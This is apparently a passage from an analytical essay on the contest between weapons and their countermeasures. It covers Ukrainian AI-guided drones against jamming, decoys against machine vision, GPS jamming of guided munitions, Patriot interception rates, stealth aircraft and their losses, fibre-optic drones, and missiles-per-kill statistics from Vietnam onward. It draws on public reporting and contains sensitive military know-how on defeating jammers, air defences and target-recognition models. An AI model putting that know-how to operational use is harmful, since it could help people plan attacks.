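Early modules could do this from 400 metres away, just outside the range of a portable jammer. By summer 2025, the fifth version of the software worked from 2,000 metres. A jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer with a range of 300 metres would need about 44 times the power to block the same control signal at 2,000 metres. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem. He dates its large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys farther behind the front.

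#### How often the drones hit

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews, and nobody seems to have compared drones with and without it against the same targets. CSIS puts the success rate under manual control at 10 to 15 per cent for most missions, but 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Autonomous navigation would make an average pilot about six times as successful and a very good one about twice as successful. A strike counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weakest point.

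There is weaker evidence for a similar figure for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. DroneXL (2026) traces its direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent to a sales pamphlet. The New York Times does describe one attack in which Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones before a Bumblebee hit the same group of buildings, despite losing its signal on the way down.

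Technicians who work with these weapons told the newspaper that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. They could still produce a large average gain, because many pilots are not highly skilled and jamming stops many manual drones.

#### Attempts to deceive machine vision

Both armies use inflatable tanks, false guns and camouflage, which CSIS says confuse recognition software as well as people. CSIS also says the software can spot decoys that fool people. Both claims could be true of different decoys, but CSIS gives no hit rates for either. Developers respond to these deceptions by frequently retraining their models on new footage. Smoke should also work, since CSIS lists fog among the conditions that degrade the cameras, but little published evidence shows troops using it against these drones.

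Most of these attacks also don't test a classifier. With pixel lock, the pilot chooses the target and the software then follows it. A decoy has to fool the pilot, and a printed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel a vehicle may have no effect on the tracking. Soldiers have also put up nets and welded cages onto vehicles, which can stop a drone however it is guided. The fighting in Ukraine is therefore good evidence that machine vision can overcome jamming, but much poorer evidence of how well it withstands deception.

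### Satellite-guided weapons

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from signals sent by satellites some 20,000 kilometres away. The signals arrive so faint that a jammer on the ground can easily drown them out. It can also imitate them, making the receiver calculate a false position.

In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of how American weapons performed under jamming. More than half of the Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10 per cent over the next several months. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who described a steeper fall to Congress, from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks.

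The Ukrainian figures rest on direct observation of the impacts, but crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and many of those impacts went unobserved, so the final rate is uncertain. Jamming may not fully explain the decline, because guided shells from other countries also became less effective for unknown reasons, including some shells that don't use satellites.

The record for the JDAM, an American guided bomb, covers a full cycle:

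- In February 2023 Ukraine began using the bombs, which surprised the Russians.
- Within weeks, jamming made some of them miss by anything from 20 metres to more than a kilometre.
- In May the United States and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems that resisted jamming better.
- Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

Even so, more than 60 per cent of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year. Ukraine also countered jamming without new guidance systems by sometimes sending drones to attack the jammers before it fired its HIMARS rockets.

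Repairing another weapon took much longer. The American GBU-39 bomb had a success rate of nearly 90 per cent when dropped from aircraft, but a version launched from the ground failed. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said troops will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside", referring to an adapted weapon that experts took to be this one. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported in March that upgraded bombs were about to arrive, at least ten months after the failure. Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine* adds that testers had fired 19 of the upgraded bombs and that some of the changes reinforced connections inside the weapon, which a software patch could not have done.

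#### Russian antennas against Ukrainian jammers

Russia has had the same problem with its glide bombs, ordinary bombs with wings and satellite guidance. Its main countermeasure is the Kometa antenna, which combines the signals from several small elements so that those arriving from a jammer's direction cancel out. The radar sidelobe canceller works on the same principle. With N elements, the receiver can in theory block up to N − 1 jammers in different directions while keeping the satellite signals, so four elements can block up to three jammers and 16 can block up to 15.

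Russian eight-element antennas, which replaced four-element ones, came to light in March 2024. A year later, Charter97's *Ukrainian Armed Forces Outsmarted Russian KABs* repeated a German newspaper's report that a new Ukrainian jammer called Lima had caused bombs to start missing within weeks. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* shows that bomb wreckage contained 12-element antennas by April 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia now mass-produces a 16-element version.

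Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty tried to measure the effect by counting craters in satellite images. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) explains the method, which assumes that few worthwhile targets lie in open fields. Near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, compared with about 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random, a ratio of 1.3. On part of the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5. It fell slightly over those months, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were adapting.

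The improvement is probably real, but the two ratios are not directly comparable. Even if every bomb at Selydove had landed outside the fields, the ratio would have been only 3.2, so fields must cover more of the ground at Huliaipole. The researchers also didn't know where the Russians had aimed. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* cites another analyst, Clement Molin, who found that about half of all glide bombs land in open terrain and that precision varies by sector from 10 to as much as 90 per cent. A rise in precision on one part of the front may therefore be a poor guide to the rest.

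Russia is also making its long-range drones less dependent on satellites. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that, like the V2U, can navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. Satellite jamming cannot affect this kind of navigation, though it presumably requires a clear view of the ground.

### Patriot and the modified missiles

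Ukraine relies on the American Patriot system to shoot down ballistic missiles. Patriot's software predicts where the incoming missile will be and sends an interceptor to meet it, which is easier if the missile follows a simple arc. A missile that swerves at ten times the acceleration of gravity for one second ends up about 50 metres from its predicted position. The interceptor can correct its course, but the PAC-3 model has to hit its target directly.

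TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* traces the first public reports. In May 2025 Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said that modified Russian missiles were manoeuvring and carrying radar decoys. In August a US inspector general's report cited the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that the manoeuvres made Patriot less consistent. In early October the Financial Times reported that the interception rate had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) repeats these figures.

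Other counts make the fall look less sudden. *Iskander*, from the British defence institute RUSI, provides the 2025 figures below. The 2026 figures come from a Kyiv Post analysis reported in NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), and they include hypersonic missiles. The 2026 launch count is an estimate from 24 Канал's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026).

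| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16 |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37 |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18 |
| September to November 2026 | 331 | 26 | 8 |

The rate therefore fell back to about its earlier level in the autumn of 2025, after an unusually good summer. RUSI's 37 per cent also covers September, so it is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times figures, and the two counts probably used different data.

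RUSI warns against treating any of these percentages as the chance of stopping a missile. Over the summer, Ukraine made 52 of its 67 interceptions in six attacks and intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks. It had only six Patriot batteries, so many missiles were aimed at places without one. But RUSI also finds a downward trend in the interception rate since about 2024 in cities known to have a Patriot.

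By November 2025 RUSI could not say what had caused the latest decline. It considered three explanations:

- **A steeper path.** The missile would dive faster, which would leave less time to react and allow sharper turns, since the available turning force rises with the square of speed. But the PAC-3 can intercept much faster missiles.
- **Better decoys.** These would fit reports of a software upgrade, though RUSI had no direct evidence of them.
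- **Larger salvos.** RUSI found this unconvincing, because Ukraine often did better against large attacks.

NV's *Patriot remains effective against upgraded Russian missiles* reports that Ihnat later insisted the system still worked well, citing an engagement in which it shot down six of nine missiles. American engineers may have improved the software since then, but they would have good reason to keep any improvement secret.

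The 8 per cent of late 2026 does not show that the better software failed, because Ukraine was short of interceptors, and software cannot make up for missing interceptors. Militarnyi's *AP* reported that even US forces in Europe faced a critical shortage, largely because of the war with Iran. Mukhina (2026), in *Why Ukraine’s new Patriot deal won’t solve its biggest air defense problem*, notes that the United States has approved the sale of 500 more interceptors to Ukraine, but they will arrive only after 2030.

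### Weeks or months?

Patt also told Congress that a new weapon is at its most efficient for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. The cases with known dates show a wider range of adaptation times.

| Change | Reported time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur loses most of its accuracy | Six weeks, or several months | Patt's statement; Ukrainian observation of impacts |
| Jamming first reduces JDAM accuracy | Weeks | Ukrainian assessment |
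| Improved JDAM guidance arrives | About three months after introduction | Ukrainian assessment |
| Jamming drives the improved JDAM to its lowest hit rate | About two months | Ukrainian assessment |
| Upgraded ground-launched bomb returns | At least ten months | Officials and unnamed sources |
| Kometa grows from eight elements to 12 | 13 months | Dates of discovery |
| FPV drones get machine vision on a large scale | About two years | Interviews and reporting |

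Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Two weeks is the time until a countermeasure appears, but a weapon can stay useful long after that, as the JDAM's 2023 results show. The longer times mostly measure how long repairs took. The antenna dates are also less exact than they look, because they record when someone noticed the new model, which Russia could have introduced earlier.

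In these cases jamming tended to take effect faster than fixes arrived. Russian crews could adjust their jammers at the front, while Ukraine had to send its complaints to the United States and wait for new equipment. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that bureaucracy slowed the process and that they got no response about Excalibur. A US defence official replied that solutions had sometimes arrived within hours or days but gave no examples. These cases probably exaggerate how quickly weapons lose effectiveness, because a weapon whose performance collapses attracts more attention than one that keeps working, such as the air-dropped GBU-39.

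### Does software make AI quicker to repair?

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses a trained model to recognise drones and cruise missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, CSIS reports, the team needs about a week to record enough of its noise to retrain the model, and then updates every station remotely. Collecting the data takes most of the time, as it does in electronic warfare reprogramming. But the drone's makers did not design its sound to deceive Zvook, and the week begins only after someone realises that a new type is in the air. The network's reported false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent does not measure how many drones it misses.

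Some improvements to AI weapons require hardware as well as software. Machine vision needs an onboard computer and sometimes a new camera, and fitting one company's recognition kit to a different drone takes several weeks to a month. Operators can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which is faster than Zhang and colleagues expected.

Testing can also be quick when a failure does little harm. One Ukrainian guidance module costs $50 to $100, so its developers can test new versions in combat and accept losing some drones. A faulty update to Patriot could result in the loss of an expensive interceptor and the building it was protecting.

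Attackers benefit from the same tools. Russian engineers have already taken apart a damaged Bumblebee, and CSIS reports that either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to slow this down, but many of them start from public vision models and open-source data, which Russian engineers can also download. Attacks often transfer between similar models, so a Russian team could test camouflage patterns on its own version thousands of times before painting a vehicle. The Ukrainian developers couldn't retrain until they had pictures of the new pattern. The paint would still have to work from the distances and angles at which drones attack, and RAND's printed patches mostly failed that test.

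## Leaving the cycle: stealth and other changes of design

When one side applies new paint and the other retrains its model, they are still competing over what a camera can recognise. Sometimes a side instead removes whatever the enemy's countermeasures act on. Armies in Ukraine did this when they connected drones to their pilots by cable, which left jammers no radio link to attack. Aircraft designers had earlier tried something similar, far more expensively, with stealth aircraft, which return very little echo to most radars, so that crews would depend less on having the right jammer for each radar.

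### What a smaller echo is worth

Designers of stealth aircraft reduce the radar cross-section, σ, by avoiding right-angled corners, which act like corner reflectors, and by tilting the surfaces so that most of a radar pulse bounces away from the radar. Absorbent materials reduce it further by turning some of the remaining energy into heat. The aircraft also carries its bombs inside, because bombs hanging under a wing would reflect strongly.

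An echo weakens with the fourth power of range, so the detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the radar cross-section σ. The burn-through range is proportional to the square root of σ. Cutting σ by a factor of 10,000 therefore cuts the detection range by a factor of 10 and the burn-through range by a factor of 100.

The table starts from the earlier example of a fighter with a radar cross-section of 5 square metres and a 100-watt jammer, and assumes that the radar detects the fighter at 200 kilometres when the jammer is off.

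| Radar cross-section (square metres) | Detection range without jamming | Burn-through range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 km | 10 km |
| 0.5 | 112 km | 3.2 km |
| 0.05 | 63 km | 1 km |
| 0.005 | 36 km | 320 m |
| 0.0005 | 20 km | 100 m |

The first tenfold cut in the radar echo leaves more than half of the detection range, so coating an ordinary fighter with absorbent paint achieves little. Reaching the bottom row requires designing the whole aircraft to reduce its echo. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft takes 13 minutes to cover 200 kilometres but only 80 seconds to cover 20, barely longer than an SA-2 battery needed to pick up a target and launch. The radar would need to transmit 10,000 times as much power to recover the lost range by power alone.

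Stealth also makes jamming much easier. An aircraft in the bottom row could keep the original burn-through range of 10 kilometres with a hundredth of a watt of jamming power. Real cross-sections are secret, and they vary with the angle and frequency of the radar.

### The F-117 over Iraq and Serbia

The American F-117, the first combat aircraft designed around stealth, flew slower than sound and carried only two bombs. In the 1991 war against Iraq it avoided loss and damage better than any other aircraft, according to a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditors, summarised in The Spokesman-Review. But the F-117 flew only at night, when gunners could not easily aim by eye, so darkness as well as stealth contributed to its record. The GAO also found reports that, on the first night, Iraqi forces had fired at some F-117s before the planes dropped their bombs, although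 the Air Force had claimed complete surprise.

The Pentagon reported that 80 per cent of the F-117's bombs hit their targets. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) put the figure at 41 to 60 per cent, which it still considered highly effective. The Air Force's favourite example was the nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where F-117s succeeded after 56 F-16s had failed. According to GAO, the F-16s attacked in daylight with unguided bombs and the F-117s at night with guided ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of stealth.

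A Pentagon official objected that the auditors had ignored how much tougher the F-117's targets were. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* said it was hard to imagine worse military advice. The official's objection has some merit, since a loss rate understates how well an aircraft performed if it flew against the best-defended targets. But the objection does not affect the finding about hits, which concerns how well the Air Force checked its own results.

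On 27 March 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an SA-3 missile shot down an F-117 near Belgrade. Air Force Materiel Command dates that type of missile to 1961. The defenders also had the P-18, an old Soviet early-warning radar that Electronic Warfare Hub (2024) says was central to the ambush. According to the account of Dragan Matić, the sergeant later identified as the man who fired, in The Aviationist's *Vega 31* (2014), the crew detected the aircraft 50 to 60 kilometres away, switched on the missile radar for no more than 17 seconds, and hit the aircraft about 13 kilometres away.

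American habits helped the Serbian missile crew. The National Interest's *The Amazing Story of How a Stealth Fighter Was Shot Down* reports that F-117s never flew in and out by the same route when they raided Baghdad, but did so over Serbia. B-52s had made the same mistake over Hanoi. The article also says that opening the bomb-bay doors enlarged the aircraft's radar echo. If the open doors increased the radar cross-section σ a hundredfold (an invented figure), the detection range would roughly triple. But The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024) reports that the aircraft was shot down on its way home after the attack, so the doors can explain the loss only if the crew found the aircraft as it dropped its bombs.

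Missiles brought down one other NATO aircraft in the campaign, an F-16 without stealth. RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002) attributes the low losses to jamming, towed decoys and other tactics, so NATO still relied on countermeasures. RAND did not expect the stealthier F-22 and F-35 to make the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) unnecessary.

### How defenders respond to stealth

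Low-frequency radar makes stealth less effective. Shaping works best when the aircraft's surfaces are much larger than the radar's wavelength. At wavelengths of a metre or more, like the P-18's, whole wings and tails reflect energy in many directions, and thin coatings absorb less of it. But these radars are less precise, because a beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With an antenna 10 metres wide, a 2-metre wave gives a beam 4 kilometres across at a range of 20 kilometres, while a 3-centimetre wave gives one 60 metres across. Low-frequency radars usually can't guide a missile by themselves, but they can direct more precise sensors towards the aircraft (The Week, 2026).

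A stealth aircraft's shape deflects radar pulses away from the transmitter, so a receiver placed elsewhere may pick them up. The receiver is also safe from anti-radiation missiles because it transmits nothing. But the stations need precise timing and reliable links. No confirmed loss of a stealth aircraft has been publicly credited to this method.

A stealth aircraft still transmits when its crew uses the radio, a datalink or a radar altimeter. The Week describes networks of passive receivers that locate these signals and combine them with other sensors' data. Crews can transmit less, but then they share less information with one another.

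**Infrared search.** An aircraft with a small radar echo can still be detected by the heat of its engine. In March 2026 Iranian ground fire reportedly damaged an F-35 over Iran. Video released by Iran seems to show an optical or infrared sensor tracking the aircraft, which took no evasive action before a missile exploded near it. 19FortyFive infers that the pilot was surprised. The weapon may have been the truck-mounted Majid, which has a range of about 8 kilometres according to Sandboxx. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power institute, writes that the Majid's sensors can detect aircraft up to 15 kilometres away and that its missile has an imaging infrared seeker. The identification of the weapon rests mostly on the video that Iran chose to release.

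Air & Space Forces Magazine argued soon afterwards that the incident strengthened the case for stealth aircraft, because the F-35 survived. Its survival is evidence of toughness or luck, but stealth had already failed by the time the missile exploded. A better argument for stealth is that few of the aircraft hit were F-35s. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged in the war with Iran, and only one was an F-35. However, the list includes accidents, friendly fire and aircraft hit on the ground, and it doesn't give the number of flights needed to calculate loss rates for stealth and non-stealth aircraft.

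Stealth therefore started a slower and more expensive cycle. Eight years passed between the F-117's first large campaign and its first loss, whereas jamming made some guided weapons less effective in Ukraine within weeks. But an air force can't update an aircraft's shape the way it updates a threat library. If defenders find a wavelength at which the aircraft stands out, the air force can change its routes and tactics, add jamming, or wait many years for a new design. CAPSS puts the price of an F-35 at $100 million, while the defenders' successes came from a missile dating from 1961 and, probably, a short-range weapon mounted on a truck.

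### Fighting from a distance

An air force can also keep its aircraft out of the defences' reach, most easily by flying higher. NATO crews stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) because of the danger from Serbian missiles. However, the GAO had found that targeting sensors in the 1991 war worked less well at greater heights and sometimes failed in cloud, smoke or dust.

Stand-off weapons let the crew stay much farther away. A cruise missile such as the American Tomahawk can fly well over 1,000 kilometres from a ship, so an air defence battery near the target cannot fire at the people who launched it. The battery can still shoot at the missile, and a jammer can interfere with the missile's navigation if that relies on satellites, as Ukrainian jammers do with Russian glide bombs.

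An attacker firing from far away also depends more on knowing where the target will be. At 800 kilometres an hour, a cruise missile needs 75 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and an SA-6 unit could leave its position in 15 minutes. Distance also makes it harder to learn whether the attack worked. The Pentagon first reported a 98 per cent success rate for Tomahawk launches in 1991, but the GAO rejected this figure as a measure of the missile's effectiveness.

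Stand-off weapons keep crews at a distance, but each can be used only once. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) puts American spending on the war with Iran at $33.4 billion by 29 June. Munitions accounted for $22.3 billion, six times as much as equipment losses. The munitions figure covers every kind of munition, so it is only an upper limit on spending on stand-off weapons.

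### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as light, so jammers can't affect the link and radio detectors have nothing to pick up. The link also works behind hills and close to the ground, where radio often fails. 24 Канал's *Украина нашла новое применение для дронов на оптоволокне* (2026) describes Ukrainian troops using these drones for ambushes.

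The share of fibre-optic drones in the Ukrainian National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent, according to Vivdych. Russia is extending fibre-optic control to larger drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, warned in November that fibre-optic versions of the fixed-wing Molniya were appearing more often in several sectors (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026). The technique may also have reached the Middle East. RUSI describes an attack on an American camp in Baghdad in which a quadcopter, possibly controlled by fibre, found targets for other drones.

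dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) points out that the spool limits the drone's range and payload, because the drone has to carry the whole cable. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres were common in 2025, and manufacturers were already testing longer ones. Fibre has since become expensive. Николаев (2026), in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*, relays a Financial Times report that the price had risen from about $4 a kilometre in the spring to $30 by November. The fibre for a 20-kilometre flight therefore went from $80 to $600, which is probably more than the rest of a basic drone costs. Николаев's outlet belongs to the Russian state and has reason to stress Ukrainian difficulties, but the figures come from the Financial Times. Drone makers' demand could reach 146 million kilometres by the end of 2026, up 155 per cent in a year and enough for about seven million flights of 20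 kilometres.

Countermeasures to fibre-optic drones are mostly mechanical. Nets and cages still work, and Chapple's *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart Barbed Wire") describes a fence-like Ukrainian device that catches and cuts the drone's trailing fibre. There are no published figures for how often it works. The device has to be in the drone's path, whereas a jammer covers everything within its radius.

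### What would do the same for a learned system?

Leaving the cycle can replace one dependence with another, as it did when fiber-optic cable freed drones from radio but made them dependent on a supply of glass fiber. Designers of learned systems have comparable choices, but they face a limit that the drone makers did not. A drone can stop accepting signals from the open air, but a model that searches for enemy vehicles has to observe them, and the enemy controls their appearance.

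Changing the sensor defeats attacks that work only in the old sensor's band. A printed pattern that fools a colour camera disappears in a radar image, however it is designed, because of the physics of radar. But the new sensor can be fooled in other ways, such as by the metal reflectors that confused RAND's radar-image model. A radar also costs more than a camera, and the enemy can detect its transmissions. Using both sensors helps only to the extent that the enemy can't fool them at the same time.

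Authentication lets a receiver reject forged messages. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. With a 128-bit code, a forger's guess has one chance in about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right. Authentication is the best proven of the options, and it can protect orders to a drone, reports from friendly units, and images on their way from the camera to the model. It does nothing against jamming, and someone has to distribute the keys and replace them after a capture. It also doesn't help a model identify enemy tanks, because their appearance carries no code. Even identifying friends remains difficult. Modern fighters carry coded transponders for this purpose, yet friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service does not give the cause, which may not have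 involved the transponders.

An army could also restrict a model to places where it controls the inputs, such as inspecting its own engines for cracks. An enemy can't paint a pattern on an engine inside a guarded workshop to fool the model, so the restriction works unless someone has tampered with the training data or bribed a mechanic. But the army would give up the uses it probably wanted most, including finding targets.

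Checking an object's size can catch some false targets. Suppose each pixel of a drone's camera covers 0.1 milliradians and a laser measures the range as 2,000 metres. Each pixel then spans 20 centimetres, so a 7-metre tank seen from the side should be about 35 pixels long. If the model labels a 10-pixel object a tank, the program can reject it because it is only 2 metres across, however high the model's confidence score. An enemy can't get past this rule by changing the pattern on a small decoy. But a full-sized inflatable tank would pass, and a real tank half hidden behind a wall might be rejected. The check also doesn't help against camouflage, because it only examines objects that the model has reported. There is little public evidence of how such checks perform against an enemy who knows the rules.

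Requiring a human decision before an attack protects against patterns that fool a network but not a person. It doesn't protect against decoys that fool both, like the drones that drew the Syrian missiles in 1982, and reviewers can't catch a vehicle that the model missed. Checking 600 possible targets an hour at 30 seconds each would also keep five people working without a break, and tired or hurried reviewers may simply accept what the model suggests.

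This last arrangement has been used most in combat, through the pixel lock on Ukrainian drones. The pilot still needs a working link until the drone locks onto its target, so most of the flight is open to jamming unless the drone also trails a fibre.

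## Missiles per aircraft downed: measuring who leads

Armed forces that pay for jammers, decoys or stealth want to know whether these have put them ahead. For surface-to-air missiles, the usual measure is missiles per aircraft downed. If crews fire 120 missiles and bring down four aircraft, the figure is 30. A rise suggests that the countermeasures are working better, and a fall suggests that the missile crews are catching up.

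### Two counts of the same war

The best-known series covers North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. Werrell's *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, takes it from a book by William Momyer, who commanded the US Seventh Air Force in the war. The CIA's *Soviet Assessment of North Vietnamese Air Defense Actions Against US Aircraft* (1973) translates a secret 1967 Soviet article by a Colonel Gryaznov, which gives the other side's series. The table compares the two series and adds later campaigns.

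| Period | Attackers' count | Defenders' count |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 1966 | 35 | 3.1 |
| 1967 | 57 | 4.8 (to mid-May) |
| 1968 | 107 | – |
| Linebacker I, 1972 | 60 | – |
| Linebacker II, December 1972 | 59 (B-52s only) or 71 (all aircraft) | – |
| Whole Vietnam War | about 47 | about 6 |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | well over 100 | – |

The Soviet figures are less than a tenth of the American ones, mostly because the two sides disagreed about how many aircraft the missiles had shot down. Gryaznov credits missile crews with 93 aircraft in 1965 and 203 in 1966, while Humble Host's blog post *A Few Words on the NVN SA-2 Defenses* counts 13 and 35. The rest of the gap comes from different counts of missiles fired. Multiplying each side's ratio by its number of aircraft gives about 120 missiles for 1965 from the Soviet figures and 230 from the American ones. The American count may be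 higher because several crews reported the same launch, but this estimate also mixes American figures from two sources.

The North Vietnamese figure for the whole war probably contains a simpler mistake, a percentage applied to the wrong total. Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War* gives the claim as 1,046 aircraft for 5,800 launches. That is exactly 31 per cent of the 3,374 fixed-wing aircraft that the United States lost in combat over North and South Vietnam together. But the SA-2s were nearly all in the North, where Werrell puts American losses to all weapons at about 1,100. Thirty-one per cent of that total would be about 340 aircraft, or 17 missiles for each. Werrell attributes only 19 per cent of the losses over the North to missiles, or about 210 aircraft. His totals for the three main campaigns add up to between 9,400 and 10,100 missiles, or roughly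 47 per aircraft.

Despite these differences, the two yearly series rise at a similar pace. Between 1965 and 1967, the American figure grew by a factor of 3.2 and the Soviet figure by a factor of 3.7. Counting the same way every year can give the right trend even if the level is badly wrong.

The figure for 1968 is much weaker evidence. It comes from 322 missiles and three aircraft, so one more loss would have cut it from 107 missiles per aircraft to about 80. Humble Host counts 12 aircraft lost to missiles that year, which would lower the figure to 27, below that for 1966. The Linebacker I figure is uncertain too. It uses Werrell's count of 46 aircraft, but he also writes that missiles, guns and fighters each seem to have caused a third of 111 losses. Missiles would then have brought down 37 aircraft, at 74 missiles each.

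### What a count of missiles includes

The measure counts every launch as a serious attempt to hit an aircraft. Gryaznov complained that Vietnamese crews sometimes fired without preparing their data or checking their equipment, and then described this as a way of scaring off American aircraft. In the CIA's *Soviet Assessment of the Effectiveness of North Vietnamese SA-2 Missile Units* (1973), another translated article, the Soviet general Vikhor describes six battalions firing at two reconnaissance drones in November 1966. The first battalion destroyed both, and the others fired eight more missiles at the falling wreckage, which raised the number used per drone from two to six.

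HistoryNet reports that 45 per cent of SA-2 launches failed. If the missiles themselves were faulty, only about ten of the 18 fired per aircraft downed in 1965 worked, and better maintenance would have lowered the ratio without any change in electronic warfare.

A crew's missiles per aircraft downed can also rise because it is fighting better. Soviet regulations called for a salvo of three missiles against a manoeuvring aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile has an independent 30 per cent chance of hitting. A crew that fires one missile at each aircraft brings down 30 per cent of them and uses 3.3 missiles for each success. A crew that fires three at each aircraft brings down 66 per cent, which protects its bridge or factory far better, but it uses 4.6 missiles for each success.

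The measure also averages over very different targets. Between late April and the beginning of September 1972, North Vietnamese troops fired 351 shoulder-launched SA-7s and brought down 26 aircraft, an average of 13.5 missiles per aircraft. Werrell breaks this down into 1.8 missiles per helicopter, 10 per slow fixed-wing aircraft and 135 per F-4. If the Americans had kept their helicopters away, the average would have risen sharply with no change in the missile or its countermeasures. They did withdraw some slow aircraft, such as the propeller-driven A-1, but the ratio does not count this as a success for the missile.

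### Linebacker II by two measures

Nalty counts the missiles fired each night during Linebacker II, the B-52 raids on the Hanoi and Haiphong areas. He writes that missile effectiveness declined rapidly after the third night, when six bombers were lost. His figures show this only if effectiveness is measured by the number of bombers lost. The sortie figures below come from Werrell's account.

| | First three nights | Last eight nights |
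|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired | 567 | 315 |
| B-52s lost | 9 | 6 |
| Missiles per B-52 lost | 63 | 53 |
| Missiles per B-52 lost or damaged | 41 | 32 |
| B-52 sorties | about 300 | 420 |
| Missiles per sortie | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| B-52s lost per 100 sorties | 3.0 | 1.4 |

By missiles per aircraft the defenders did slightly better on the later nights, while by losses per sortie they did only half as well. The two measures are connected:

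losses per sortie = missiles per sortie ÷ missiles per aircraft downed

Dividing missiles fired per sortie by missiles fired per aircraft downed gives a loss rate of 3 per cent for the first three nights (1.9 ÷ 63) and 1.4 per cent for the rest (0.75 ÷ 53). The bombers became safer because the missile crews fired 60 per cent fewer missiles per sortie. Nalty explains that the crews were running out of missiles because American mining and bombing had stopped North Vietnam from replacing those it used.

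The small improvement from 63 to 53 missiles per bomber downed means little. If one more bomber had survived the later nights, the figure would have been 63 in both periods. Results also varied widely from night to night, from 182 missiles without a loss on 19 December to 20 missiles per bomber on the 21st, the night the Americans began changing their tactics. The missile count is also in doubt, because Werrell gives 1,285 for the whole operation and Nalty 882. If all the extra missiles belonged to the later nights, the figure for those nights would be 120, and the missile crews would seem to have got much worse.

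Werrell's loss rates by model also raise doubts about the new tactics. The B-52D lost 1.6 per cent of its sorties on the first three nights and 1.8 per cent over the whole operation, so its rate on the later nights must have been higher, at about 1.9 per cent. All of the improvement came from the B-52G, which lost 4.9 per cent on the first three nights. The planners then kept the Gs with older, weaker jammers away from the most dangerous targets and lost no more of them. The B-52D rates come from very few losses (three on the first three nights and six later), and the targets changed too, but the rates provide no evidence that the new tactics made a B-52D safer.

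The same data contain better evidence of the jammers' effect. About 10 per cent of the missiles fired at B-52Gs hit, compared with 3 per cent of those fired at B-52Ds, or about 10 missiles per hit against 33. The missile, crews and campaign were the same. The two models did not always fly the same routes, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is closer to a test of the equipment than any comparison between years.

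### Missile boats: a clearer result

The missile boat battles of 1973 give clearer evidence. The Styx, a Soviet anti-ship missile, used a small radar in its nose to search for a ship near the end of its flight. By the usual counts, Egyptian boats fired four at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, and three hit and sank it. In the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971, Indian boats scored eight hits with nine missiles. In October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 50 at Israeli missile boats, and all of them missed.

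Missiles per hit went from 1.3 to 1.1 and then became undefined, because no missiles hit. The hit rate is more useful here. If each missile had still had even a one-in-ten chance of hitting, 50 misses in a row would have happened about once in 200 such wars. Missiles fired together may fail for the same reason, so the true odds are less extreme, but the change is far too large to be luck. The result is also little disputed, because the loss of a missile boat is hard to hide.

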